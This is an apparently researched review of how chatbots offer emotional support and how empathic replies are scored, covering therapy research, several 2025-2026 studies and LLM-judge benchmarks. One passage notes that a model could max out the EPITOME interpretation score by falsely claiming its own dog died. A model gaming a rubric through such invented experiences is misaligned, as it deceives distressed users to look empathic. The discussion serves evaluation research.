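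In a 1988 study by Clara Hill and colleagues, clients watched recordings of their own therapy sessions and rated questions among the least helpful things their therapists had done. Yet clients whose therapists used more open questions and paraphrases became less anxious over the course of treatment. Questions can be hard work at the time and still be useful. The low ratings may also reflect therapists asking more questions when a client is saying little and the session is already going badly. This research doesn't establish that questions make clients feel less understood, but it is a good reason not to assume that more questions are better.

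### Two systems built to ask

Two recent systems are designed to start with questions. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) report further results from their two-week trial of a Claude-based support app that began each conversation by asking what had happened. The 19 users completed 1,093 sessions and rated their mood on a nine-point scale before and after each one.

In interviews, 14 of the 19 participants said they valued the clarifying and follow-up questions. One felt that the app had a good grasp of things after "going back and forth three, four times". Another started writing shorter openings and waiting for the app's questions, but said the questions weren't always on "the right track".

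The app's private estimates of users' emotions were almost unrelated to how well understood people felt. Users never saw these estimates, so Quan and colleagues think users' ratings reflect the understanding the app showed in conversation. This is some evidence that asking good questions can matter more than identifying a feeling exactly.

Users' moods rose by 0.56 points on average in sessions where they made no correction and fell by 0.27 points in sessions where they did. The app asked for a correction only when a user had rated its understanding at 4 or below out of 7, so users already felt poorly understood in those sessions, and the difference doesn't show that correcting a chatbot is bad for people. The trial also had no comparison group, and people's moods often recover after a bad moment whether or not an app asks them about it.

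Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PsyProbe*, describe a more elaborate way to choose a question. PsyProbe, a Korean counselling chatbot, keeps a picture of the user with six slots:

- the problem as the user presents it
- what set it off
- what keeps it going
- older vulnerabilities behind it
- strengths and support
- effects on daily life

After each message, the program gives every slot a gap score. It adds 0.40 if the slot is empty, 0.45 if little evidence supports its contents, 0.20 if the source of that evidence is weak, and 0.15 if the latest message added nothing to the slot. It caps the total at 1. A language model then writes candidate questions for the slots with the highest scores, taking recent messages into account.

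Suppose the user with the dog wrote to PsyProbe. The message clearly states the problem, so the slot for the problem would score 0. It doesn't mention daily life, so that slot would get all four penalties, which add up to 1.20, and the program would cap the score at 1. The program would therefore probably ask something like "How have you been sleeping?" A counsellor might reasonably want to know this, but it has nothing to do with the father or the dog. The information the program lacks may not be what the user wants to talk about.

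PsyProbe partly guards against this. Before it sends a reply, a separate step checks whether the question fits the user's last message and whether it repeats an earlier one, then keeps, replaces or deletes the question. PsyProbe also holds back most questions about strengths and support, because they tend to turn the conversation towards solutions too early.

Twenty-seven people each discussed a problem of their own in three sessions, one with PsyProbe, one with GPT-4o and one with a certified counsellor. PsyProbe also ran on GPT-4o, so the two chatbots differed mainly in their design.

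| | GPT-4o | PsyProbe | Counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of utterances that were questions | 26% | 82% | 83% |
| Naturalness (out of 5) | 2.87 | 3.72 | 4.19 |
| Willingness to continue (0 to 2) | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| Empathy (out of 5) | 3.77 | 3.84 | 4.52 |

PsyProbe asked about three times as many questions as plain GPT-4o, and people were much more willing to go on talking to it. This is an ambiguous benefit, because a question can also serve to keep someone using a product. PsyProbe's empathy rating was almost the same as GPT-4o's. The human counsellor asked questions at almost the same rate as PsyProbe but scored far higher for empathy, so the number of questions can't explain the counsellor's lead. Park and colleagues think the counsellors reflected what people said in richer and more varied ways. If participants knew which supporter was human, the label effect may have contributed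 too.

PsyProbe also differed from plain GPT-4o in its memory and planning, so even the gains in the table may not be due to the questions. The researchers built a version without the question module, but they measured only how closely its replies matched the counsellors' in wording and meaning. None of these studies made the simplest comparison, which is to send people the same reply with and without its question, as in Replies B and C, and ask how well understood they feel.

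### When questions become an interrogation

*Constructive questions*, an analysis of how therapists' questions work, points out that a question is hard for clients to ignore and directs their attention to one part of their experience. Questions also carry assumptions that people usually don't challenge. "Why did you decide to do it today?" assumes that the decision needs a reason, and a user who keeps thinking about having picked the day could easily hear blame in it. "What was this morning like?" asks about the same events without implying blame.

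Some questions press people to admit something. The therapists in Dehl and colleagues' study sometimes voiced what they thought a patient was silently thinking about them, for instance by suggesting that a boy might be wondering whether the therapist really cared. Patients often avoided answering by staying silent, laughing or saying "I dunno". The study included only three patients, and avoiding an answer doesn't prove that the question did harm. But a user who feels pressured by a chatbot's question may end the conversation.

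The number of questions doesn't reliably predict whether a conversation feels like an interrogation. Dehl's therapists averaged nearly 70 in a session, and PsyProbe's human counsellors asked them almost constantly. Asking several questions in one message is harder to defend. "How old was she? Was she in pain? Did the vet recommend it? Is anyone with you?" may be kindly meant, but it reads like an intake form, and the user has to choose which question to answer or work through the list. A single question is easier to answer, especially if the supporter has first shown understanding of what the user already said. One user of Quan's app described being asked to clarify something and then getting an attempt at empathy, which suggests that the understanding can also come after the question.

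Whether a follow-up question makes someone feel understood depends largely on what the supporter does with the answer. Nine users of the app said their corrections didn't last or they had eventually given up making them, and one had to "list it all over again" after an earlier conversation the same day. People who have to repeat themselves have good reason to think they weren't listened to the first time.

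Suppose the user answers Reply C's question with "She used to wait at the window for him. She kept doing it after he died." If the supporter then asks "And how old was she?", they are treating the answer as one more fact to collect. "So she was missing him too" responds to what the user said, and the user can continue without another question.

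## When to listen, when to advise and how much to say

Reply D, the condolence with five coping tips, would probably annoy someone whose father's dog died this morning. But if the same user wrote again three weeks later, "Evenings are the worst, that's when I walked her. What do other people do?" the same tips would answer their question.

Support should match what the person wants at the time, but people often don't say what they want, and they may not know. Hill's three stages (exploration, insight, action) give supporters a default order for such cases. Exploration comes first partly because a supporter who has read a single message rarely knows enough to advise well, and partly because a very distressed person may not be able to take much in. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, explain that acute stress narrows attention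 and reduces working memory, which is why crisis support puts listening before information and problem-solving.

Hill's order can conflict with what the user wants. Someone who has thought about a decision for months and asks for a recommendation may find exploration tedious. The order therefore makes most sense as a default when the user hasn't shown what they want.

*SENSE-7* provides some of the best evidence that users care whether a chatbot gives the kind of response they need. In this study, 109 employees of a large technology company brought 695 of their own problems and tasks to chatbots based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, then rated the replies on seven qualities. One was "response appropriateness", which covers knowing when to listen, validate or advise. When asked which qualities mattered most, participants put appropriateness second, after understanding the user's perspective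 and just ahead of understanding the user's feelings.

The researchers call unwanted advice a common frustration, but they don't report how many people complained of it. One participant who wrote about a difficult boss rated a reply "very poor" for "jumping to solutions right away". Another, who was worried about several projects at once, got seven productivity tips. When the participant replied that this was overwhelming, the chatbot apologised and sent three more. Advice could also be welcome. An anxious participant found it "really helpful" that the chatbot acknowledged the anxiety before suggesting what to do.

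Conversations with at least one reply that the user rated poor scored about 0.66 points lower for overall empathy on a five-point scale, which is a large effect. The researchers take this to mean that one bad moment can spoil a conversation. But participants gave all these ratings after the conversation ended, so people already disappointed with it may have rated individual replies lower.

### A user who only wants a fact

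Participants in *SENSE-7* thought empathy was relevant to only 46% of the chatbots' replies, which makes sense because 44% of the conversations were about information tasks such as writing or learning a skill. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) tried to determine, before anyone answers a health question, whether it calls for empathy. They distinguish emotional reactions, which express warmth or concern, from interpretations, which show an understanding of the patient's feelings or circumstances. "What is the use of Tylenol?" calls for neither. "Will chemo be fatal?" doesn't mention feelings, but the researchers class it as a sign of distress that calls for an interpretation.

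Two trained annotators labelled 1,296 real questions. Their labels for emotional reactions matched on 76% of the questions, and their labels for interpretations matched on 69%. After correction for chance, agreement was only moderate (0.52 and 0.40, where 1 is perfect). Some of the disagreement comes from the categories, which separate similar questions. For example, wondering whether to see a doctor counts as distressing uncertainty, but asking whether to be concerned about an ankle that swelled after a long walk counts as neutral.

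GPT-4o flagged 100 questions as describing serious symptoms that called for an emotional reaction, although the annotators had thought none was needed. One of the researchers reviewed 25 of these and judged GPT-4o right about 40%, mostly because the annotators had no medical training and had missed how serious a condition was. Another 16% were debatable. In the remaining 44%, GPT-4o had wrongly flagged vivid but minor complaints, such as a numb lip after dental trouble.

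Randhawa and colleagues also trained a small classifier that predicted the annotators' labels well, but they tested it only on questions where the two annotators had agreed, which excluded the hardest cases. They didn't ask the patients what they wanted.

Some people who ask factual questions are plainly upset. The user with the dog might ask, "How long do vets keep ashes?" A reply could answer first and then add "I'm sorry about her." If the user didn't want sympathy, they have only four extra words to read. Three sentences of validation before the answer would make it harder to find.

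### A user who asks for advice at once

Models generally offer solutions too readily, but they can also give emotional support to someone who asked for a decision. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 online posts with the highest-scoring reply from each post's community. The models used therapeutic language even on practical topics, where the community rarely did. On a post about sharing expenses with a partner who earned more, the top commenter proposed a 60/40 split, while the model wrote about honouring one's boundaries and staying open to the partner's perspective.

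The mismatch can be more serious. Another woman wrote that her partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top reply called this abuse and told her to leave, while the model asked whether she had tried talking to him about her feelings. The model's question implied that the problem was poor communication. That is also a judgement about the relationship, and probably a worse one than the top reply's, though strangers who have heard only one side of a story can be too quick to tell people to leave. Most of the four models were small and cheap (GPT-4.1-nano, for example), so stronger models may do better.

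Even when someone asks for advice, a chatbot may need to ask a question first. A participant in *SENSE-7* asked for "prescriptive guidance" on losing weight and preparing for a week-long backpacking trip. The chatbot gave general tips, and the participant had to give four rounds of feedback to get a usable plan. The participant said the chatbot never asked follow-up questions, which would have been appropriate. A sensible rule might be to ask when the answer would change the advice, and otherwise to give it.

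### A user who is still telling the story

When someone is partway through a story, the best reply may be a minimal response such as "mm-hm". In *When Less Is More*, Qi (2026) studied how often these responses occur in counselling data and whether models produce them. Qi's definition includes brief empathic remarks, such as "that sounds really hard", if they contain no question or advice and don't change the subject.

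Qi searched seven datasets in Chinese, Japanese and English for minimal responses, meaning short counsellor messages followed by a longer message from the client, then had a language model check each one in context. The four datasets of conversations written by language models contained 74 minimal responses among about 911,000 counsellor messages. Minimal responses were far more common in the three datasets collected from people, where they made up 21% of counsellors' turns in transcripts of face-to-face sessions, and 4% and 5% in two sets of text chats.

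Qi then picked several hundred moments when a human counsellor had given a minimal response, and asked models to write the next message instead. Qi tested GPT-5.4 twice in Chinese and Japanese, first telling it only to reply as a professional counsellor, then telling it to prefer a minimal response while the client was expressing emotions or describing experiences. Two other language models judged the replies for quality and for how likely they were to interrupt the client.

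| Who replied | Minimal responses | Quality (maximum 2.25) | Interruption (0 to 5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: GPT-5.4 by default | 0% | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| Chinese: GPT-5.4 when told | 97% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Chinese: human counsellors | 100% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Japanese: GPT-5.4 by default | 0% | 2.12 | 2.81 |
| Japanese: GPT-5.4 when told | 82% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Japanese: human counsellors | 100% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

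By default, GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response. Its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, compared with five for the human counsellors, and earned almost perfect marks for quality. The counsellors got less than a quarter of the available marks because the quality score rewards comprehensiveness and professionalism, which short replies such as "mm-hm" mostly lack. Across all the models and datasets, higher quality scores went with higher interruption scores (a correlation of 0.89).

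This is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 can write minimal responses but doesn't do so unprompted, and that a general quality score can penalise them heavily. It is weaker evidence about timing, because every test case was a moment when a counsellor had given a minimal response. A program that always wrote "mm-hm" would have scored 100%. A fair test of timing would include moments that call for a fuller reply. Unlike the models, the judges of interruption could also see that the client carried on talking in the next message.

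Training data seems to affect how often a model gives minimal responses. A Japanese model gave them in 3% of cases by default, but a version trained on human counselling chats gave them in 83%. Two Chinese models trained on synthetic counselling almost never gave them. Training on human data doesn't always produce a high rate, though, as a Chinese model trained on it reached only 13%.

### Does "mm-hm" belong in a written chat?

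In speech, a listener can say "mm-hm" while the other person is still talking. By the time a chatbot user sends a message, they have usually reached a stopping point and want an answer. If the user with the dog got "I see" in reply, they could reasonably feel brushed off.

Still, human counsellors do use minimal responses in text, in roughly one message in every 20 to 25. One reason is that people often send a story in pieces. In one of the Japanese chats, a client breaks off mid-sentence after writing that the pandemic has put their business at risk. The counsellor types "(I'm listening)", and the client goes on to describe asking the local authority about funding. A human counsellor could also have waited, but most chatbots answer every message, so the closest they can get to waiting is a very short reply.

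A short written reply probably works better if it includes a detail the user gave. Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy as an NLP Task*, studied a text-based support service where volunteers used cues like "Oh wow...3 years?" A psychologist who reviewed the sessions said such remarks make the user feel "heard and seen". The volunteer's remark repeats one fact and reacts to it, which "I see" doesn't do. "Oh no, not her too" would do the same for the user with the dog.

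The spoken habit of giving minimal responses, such as "Hmm", probably belongs in chat too, but mainly when a message is visibly unfinished. This is a guess, because Qi collected no ratings from clients and didn't test minimal responses over a whole conversation. Qi also warns that a counsellor who keeps replying "Hmm" could seem mechanical or irritating. If an unfinished story mentions pills on the table, the user's safety matters more than letting them finish.

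### Good replies and poor sessions

A reply can look excellent by itself and still leave the user little room in the conversation. Iftikhar and colleagues took 27 text sessions in which trained volunteers had used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. They gave the users' messages to a GPT model instructed to follow the same method. Seven of the service's volunteers had refined these instructions over more than a year. Three clinical psychologists then rated both versions of each session without being told which was which.

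| Skill (0 to 6) | Human volunteers | GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Collaboration | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Guided discovery (helping users reach their own conclusions) | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Pacing | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Setting an agenda | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The model was better organised than the volunteers, but the psychologists thought it lectured. One said that collaboration "kind of goes away" when one side talks for so long. The volunteers wandered off topic and sometimes talked too much about themselves, though the psychologists also credited their small talk with building trust.

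The design put the model at some disadvantage. The users had written their messages in reply to a human volunteer, so in the simulated sessions they couldn't object to a lecture or answer the model's questions. The instructions to follow a manual may also have made the model more rigid. The ratings came from psychologists, so they don't establish how well understood the users felt.

Fonseca and colleagues studied conversations in which simulated people responded to the models' replies. GPT-4.1 played seven relatives of someone who had just received a dementia diagnosis, and four models advised them. The advisers wrote between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much as the relatives. A fifth model judged the conversations and counted between 0.7 and 4.3 cases per conversation in which an adviser started solving the problem before exploring it. It found no case of an adviser rushing past an emotion, so a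 model can acknowledge feelings consistently and still advise too soon.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 had nearly the same ratio of talking to listening, but the judge gave them 31 and 23 out of 36 for crisis skills, so the amount of talking doesn't fully explain the scores. People can read much faster than they can listen, so a ratio that would be oppressive in speech may be tolerable on a screen. In *SENSE-7*, reply length had no significant effect on empathy ratings, even though one chatbot's replies were nearly three times as long as another's. Length may matter less to someone who wants help with a document than to someone who is trying to talk.

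### Several moves in one message

A supporter who can send only one message has good reason to combine several moves in it, as Reply D does. In a chat, the supporter can save some for later messages, as human supporters in ESConv usually did.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether combining strategies in a single turn helps. They trained versions of a small Llama model on ESConv and had each one support a distressed person played by GPT-5. A conversation counted as a success if GPT-5, which also acted as judge, decided within ten turns that the person's distress had eased enough. The version limited to one strategy per turn succeeded in 13.9% of conversations, and two versions that could combine strategies succeeded in 16.2% and 17.7%. With 130 test conversations, those two versions had only three and five more successes.

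The researchers then taught the versions that could combine strategies to reason before replying and trained them further with rewards, after which their success rates rose to 35% and 40%. But the single-strategy version got neither improvement, so most of the gain could have come from the reasoning and extra training. Even then, the models combined strategies in only about 8% of their replies when they continued real ESConv dialogues. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model never succeeded as supporters. It is hard to believe that none of them can comfort anyone, so the measure of success may be flawed.

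Three human annotators also preferred the more heavily trained versions, but their rankings have the same problem. The results suggest that combining moves does no obvious harm, though they don't show that it helps. They also provide little evidence about replies with five or more moves, and the models' single answers to Reddit posts typically had that many.

### Too early and too late

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can mistime advice over weeks as well as within a chat. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people and had them talk to a Gemma 4 model with a memory. After 30 sessions, some of the simulated users had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety.

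The researchers sorted the model's advice into immediate calming, links to continuing support, and long-term care. They compared it with the user's state, which ranged from acute crisis to rebuilding a routine. They counted advice as premature if it suited a later state than the user's, except for advice the user had asked for and some urgent safety advice. They counted it as lagging if the model was still offering immediate calming to a user who was ready for more.

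In simulated conversations about a crisis, 7.4% of the model's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same simulations. Premature advice was most common when users became upset and then withdrew. When users were ready to move on, 19% of the advice lagged behind their needs in crisis conversations and 14% in calm ones. For anxiety, the figures were 26% and 12%. For example, someone who had recovered from a panic attack and wanted to plan ahead might still get breathing exercises.

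These rates depend on the researchers' rules as well as on the model. Users had to show signs of progress in two messages to count as having moved to the next state, so a model that responded to the first sign could appear premature. The users were also simulated, so none could say whether the advice felt rushed.

Holding back advice can leave users without help they need. Min and colleagues found that the model often left out support that clinicians expected, most commonly following up or helping to plan next steps. A user who mentioned suicidal thoughts last week may not want a plan today but might still want someone to ask how they are.

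## How supportive replies are scored

A supportive reply's score depends a lot on who gives it. Suppose different people score Reply B, the guess that putting the dog down may feel like losing the father again, out of 5 for empathy. The recipient would know whether the guess was right, while a bystander could judge only how the reply sounds. An expert, such as a therapist or a communication researcher, could compare it with a theory of good support. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares replies, usually with a rubric (a written list of criteria). Researchers who need thousands of scores often use one because it costs far less than a person.

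These judges can disagree sharply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that experts, crowdworkers and language models gave to 200 text conversations about personal problems. In one of the four datasets, the people who received the replies had also rated them. On six items, crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more than experts did (a median agreement of 0.33 versus 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers point out that this may be because crowdworkers and recipients both tend to rate generously. Even so, expert scores seem to be a poor substitute for asking the recipient.

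### EPITOME's three scales

EPITOME is a widely used scheme for scoring single replies. Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed it with clinical psychologists for replies on peer-support sites, and described it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). It has three scales, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The examples below are replies to someone who wrote that they were about to have an anxiety attack.

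| Scale | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings and experiences the person hasn't stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

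Advice and factual information earn nothing on any of the scales. The four replies about the dog would score roughly as follows:

| Reply | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations | Total (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: condolence and validation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B: specific reflection | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C: B with a question | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D: A with five tips | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

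Some of these scores are debatable. "Losing someone you love is incredibly hard" gets a 1 here because the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study rated a similar remark, "Being alone is difficult", as weak. Reply C's question is specific but doesn't name a feeling, so a strict coder might give it a 1 too.

The generic condolence scores higher than the specific reflection. EPITOME has no separate scale for specificity, and a strong interpretation doesn't need to be very specific, so "This must be so painful" would earn the same 2 as Reply B. Describing a similar experience also counts as a strong interpretation, so a language model could get full marks for interpretation by falsely claiming that its own dog had died.

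An experiment in the same paper suggests that the scores depend little on the user's message. Eight trained crowdworkers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, and Sharma and colleagues trained a program to predict the labels. When they hid the original post from the program, its accuracy on interpretations fell only from 87.5% to 86.0% on data from TalkLife, a peer-support network. This is partly because 78% of those replies contained no interpretation, so "none" was usually the correct label. But no program could measure a reply's specificity without the user's message. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) also cites a finding that models tend not to use the message a reply is answering.

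The researchers then ran their program on 235,000 TalkLife interactions and compared its scores with what the original posters did next. Posters "liked" strongly empathic replies 45% more often than replies without empathy. Replies with strong exploration got 44% fewer likes than replies with no exploration, but 47% more answers. Scoring replies by likes would penalise questions, while scoring them by answers would reward them. Neither likes nor answers directly measure whether posters felt understood. For example, people may answer a question just because someone asked it.

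The exploration scale can reward advice phrased as a question. In a small demonstration, three people rewrote replies using feedback from the program, and the replies' average total score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. One person replaced a suggestion to try meditation with a story about having the same struggle, followed by "Have you considered trying meditation?" The researchers cite that question as an improvement in exploration.

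### How reliable LLM judges are

Kumar and colleagues used EPITOME and three other rubrics, which have 21 items in total. Three experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored every conversation. The three models gave similar scores, so the main analysis uses Gemini's. The study measured agreement with a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another (0.58) and well above the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts (0.33).

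Agreement varied a lot between items:

| Item | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores feelings and experiences (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Communicates understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Demonstrates understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
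| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Questions and advice are easy to spot in a reply. Understanding matters most for feeling heard, but it is much harder to score, even for experts. Gemini's figures for understanding were higher than the experts', but the researchers compared individual experts with each other and compared Gemini with the median of all three, which is more stable. The higher figures therefore don't mean that Gemini outperformed the experts.

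Gemini was poor at detecting when a supporter dismissed someone's emotions. Dismissals may have been rare in the 50 conversations with this item, which can lower the agreement figure. The weakness is still worrying in a judge of emotional support, because a dismissive reply is one of the clearest ways to make someone feel unheard.

Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 items. In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", and the experts marked it as dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated emotions, encouraged elaboration or demonstrated understanding.

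Longer rubrics don't necessarily measure more things. One of the four rubrics has nine items, including separate ratings of how understood, validated, accepted and cared for a reply would make someone feel. The experts' ratings on eight of the items overlapped so much that the separate scores added little.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications*, coauthor Matthew Groh attributes the models' success to learning "the grammar and idioms of empathic expression". This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that an LLM judge could overrate a reply that uses empathic language well but misses what the user meant.

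### HEART: choosing between two replies

Choosing the better of two replies is often easier than giving each a number. *HEART* uses such choices to compare people with language models. The researchers took 280 conversations from ESConv and cut each off just after the help-seeker had revealed distress or asked for help. They added 20 in which a language model had rewritten the help-seeker's messages to be hostile. For each of the 300 dialogues, three people from a pool of 12 wrote the next message, and so did each model. People and models could write at most three sentences, which removes most of the advantage models get from writing more.

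The rubric has five criteria. Empathic responsiveness means validating the person's feelings, attunement means tracking the details of the conversation, and resonance means moving the conversation forward, for instance with a question. Human alignment means the reply sounds like something a thoughtful person might say. Task-following means it stays within the supporter's role and safety limits and addresses what the person wants.

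Only the LLM judges saw this rubric. The human raters chose the message that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way. When comparing a model's reply with a person's, they chose the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and called 17.4% a tie. Excluding ties, the models won about 57% of the time. This lead is fairly modest, but it averages over both weak and strong models. The figures are also somewhat uncertain because, according to another part of the paper, raters could not choose a tie.

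To turn thousands of choices into one ranking, *HEART* uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every writer *i* a strength θᵢ. The probability that *i*'s reply beats *j*'s is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The researchers find the strengths that best fit the choices, giving more weight to decisive wins. They then convert each strength into an Elo-style rating, like those of chess players:

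rating = 1500 + 400 × (θᵢ − average θ) / ln 10

GPT-5 came first with 1611.8 points, and the best human replies (apparently the top-scoring of the three for each dialogue) scored 1510.0. Multiplying the 101.8-point difference by ln 10 and dividing by 400 gives a difference in strength of 0.586. Since exp(0.586) is about 1.80, the probability that GPT-5's reply beats the best human one is 1.80 / (1.80 + 1), or 64%, so a lead of 100 points means winning roughly two times in three.

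It is unclear whose choices the ratings are based on. The same table gives GPT-5 an overall win rate of 85.9% from the LLM judges, but its rating of 1611.8 implies a win rate of only about 66% against an average opponent. The two columns can't both be simple summaries of the same choices, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Polaris 4.0 came second, with a score of 1604.0. Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris, led the study, and the paper includes some praise for the model's speed. The judges didn't know which system had written each reply, so the company's role doesn't make the result wrong. But the company also helped design the criteria, so an independent test would be more convincing.

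Across 1,125 comparisons, the LLM judges agreed with the human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the human raters agreed with each other (79.5%). Agreement fell to 61.3% in ambiguous cases, where neither the human raters nor the judges had a clear favourite (chance would give 50%). When the judges disagreed with the human raters, they were more likely to favour warm but generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

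This bias would favor Reply A over Reply B. Using several LLM judges may not remove it, because judges from different companies agreed with each other (85.9%) more often than they agreed with people. The models may well share a bias toward generic warmth. LLM judges can also undervalue very short replies, as Qi found with minimal responses.

### Scoring how precisely a reply explores feelings

Not every LLM judge prefers generic warmth. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACET, a test that includes a score for "emotion deepening". A reply scores well on emotion deepening if it helps someone explore a feeling precisely without deciding in advance what the feeling is.

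In one example, a user feels uncomfortable because their boss keeps praising a younger colleague. A poor reply asks whether the discomfort is mainly about unfair task allocation, which invites a yes or no and assumes the cause. A better reply repeats the word "uncomfortable" and asks what that is like. It suggests the user may find the situation unfair, feel unseen, or feel something else. By this standard, Reply C's question is open and specific but explores a memory of the dog. "What's been the hardest part of today?" would explore the user's feelings more directly, though it would fit many other messages.

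Gemini 2.5 Pro compared replies from nine models in pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into ratings. English replies longer than 300 words needed a clearer advantage to win. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, came first for emotion deepening in both English and Chinese. GPT-5 was among the best at identifying emotions in the multiple-choice parts of FACET, but its English replies ranked eighth out of nine overall.

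*HEART* ranked GPT-5 first and Kimi K2 fifth. The different instructions may explain much of this reversal. A three-sentence reply has no room for the structured advice and "optional solution menus" that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-5's replies. Empathy rankings may therefore depend as much on the instructions as on the models.

The choice of judge matters too. The researchers compared several candidate judges' ratings with those of professional counsellors and picked Gemini partly because it penalised "correct but formulaic" replies. They then report that replies with phrases like "I understand how you feel" got lower ratings, and conclude that users find such repetition inauthentic. But no users rated these replies. Because the judge was chosen partly for penalising formulaic replies, its low ratings are useful mainly if the counsellors were right about what users want. Gemini also rated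 its own replies, without being told they were its own, whereas HEART's judges did not assess models from their own family.

### Scoring a whole conversation

Several benchmarks now score a model's behavior over many turns. The original EQ-Bench tested whether models could judge emotions and their intensity. According to Lv and colleagues, EQ-Bench 3 instead puts the model through multi-turn role-plays of difficult situations, such as a relationship conflict or a workplace mediation. The model has to act on its understanding as the situation develops.

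SentientBench goes further by having the simulated user keep score. It uses a method that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, call SAGE. A language model plays a character with a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The character also has rules for how they would react to different kinds of reply. After each message from the chatbot, the conversation proceeds in steps:

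1. The simulated user reasons about how the message affects the character's feelings.
2. It updates a number that represents the character's emotional state.
3. It decides what the character would say next, given that state.
4. It sends the reply, and the chatbot answers.

The number at the end is the chatbot's score. Suppose a character sends the message about the dog and secretly hopes someone will ask about the father. Reply C would probably raise the number, and Reply D might lower it. If another character sent the same message because they wanted to know how to get through the week, the replies could have the opposite effects. This is an advantage over EPITOME, which gives a reply the same score whatever the user wanted.

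The evidence that the score reflects human feelings is weak. In 100 scenarios, it correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess counselling relationships. But DeepSeek-V3 both played the users and filled in the questionnaire, based on the characters' private thoughts. The correlation therefore shows only that the model was fairly consistent with itself, and a person in the same conversation might have felt differently.

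*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a reply can have a strong effect in the wrong direction. It turns real conversations into scenarios in which each simulated user has a mixture of needs to be understood, to have someone share the feeling, and to get help moving forward. The users also differ in how easily they open up.

In this system, the model under test talks to a simulated user with a stable personality and a long-term memory. A judge looks for evidence of progress on each criterion, and a director uses the results to steer the conversation. A fixed rule turns the judge's evidence into scores, which is meant to stop elegant wording from earning extra points.

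EMPA then scores the conversation for direction (whether the replies address this user's needs), cumulative effect (how far the user has moved in total) and stability (whether progress continues or keeps reversing). If the user with the dog mainly needed someone to understand what the dog had meant to them, five increasingly emotional condolences would score poorly on direction, even though each would raise a score that measured only warmth.

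### Users who are hard to help

Simulated users are often too easy to help. According to Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, they tend to explain their problems clearly, answer questions constructively and feel better within a few turns. The researchers asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients, talk to Chinese support chatbots and then describe what had gone wrong. The counsellors said the chatbots gave advice too early, offered repetitive validation, agreed too much and missed feelings that clients had only hinted at.

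The researchers then built a simulated user who might give minimal answers, reject help, withhold information or become more upset. They left out explicit signs of suicide risk, so this is not a test of crisis care. They also added four criteria to an existing set of ten, each scored from 1 to 5:

- Deep emotional understanding: the chatbot infers feelings and needs behind what the user says.
- Guided exploration: it helps the user clarify the problem before offering advice.
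- Balanced emotional support: it accepts the user's feelings without endorsing a one-sided view.
- Authentic and grounded support: it bases its support on the user's own words and experiences.

The last criterion comes close to measuring specificity. A conversation full of replies like Reply A would get about a 2, the score for support that is "mostly generic comfort or fixed phrases".

Seventeen systems talked to simulated users based on 50 challenging cases, once with an ordinary simulated user and once with a difficult one. Qwen3-Max, another language model, scored the conversations. Here are four of the results:

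| System | Empathy, ordinary user | Empathy, difficult user | Guided exploration, difficult user | Grounded support, difficult user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
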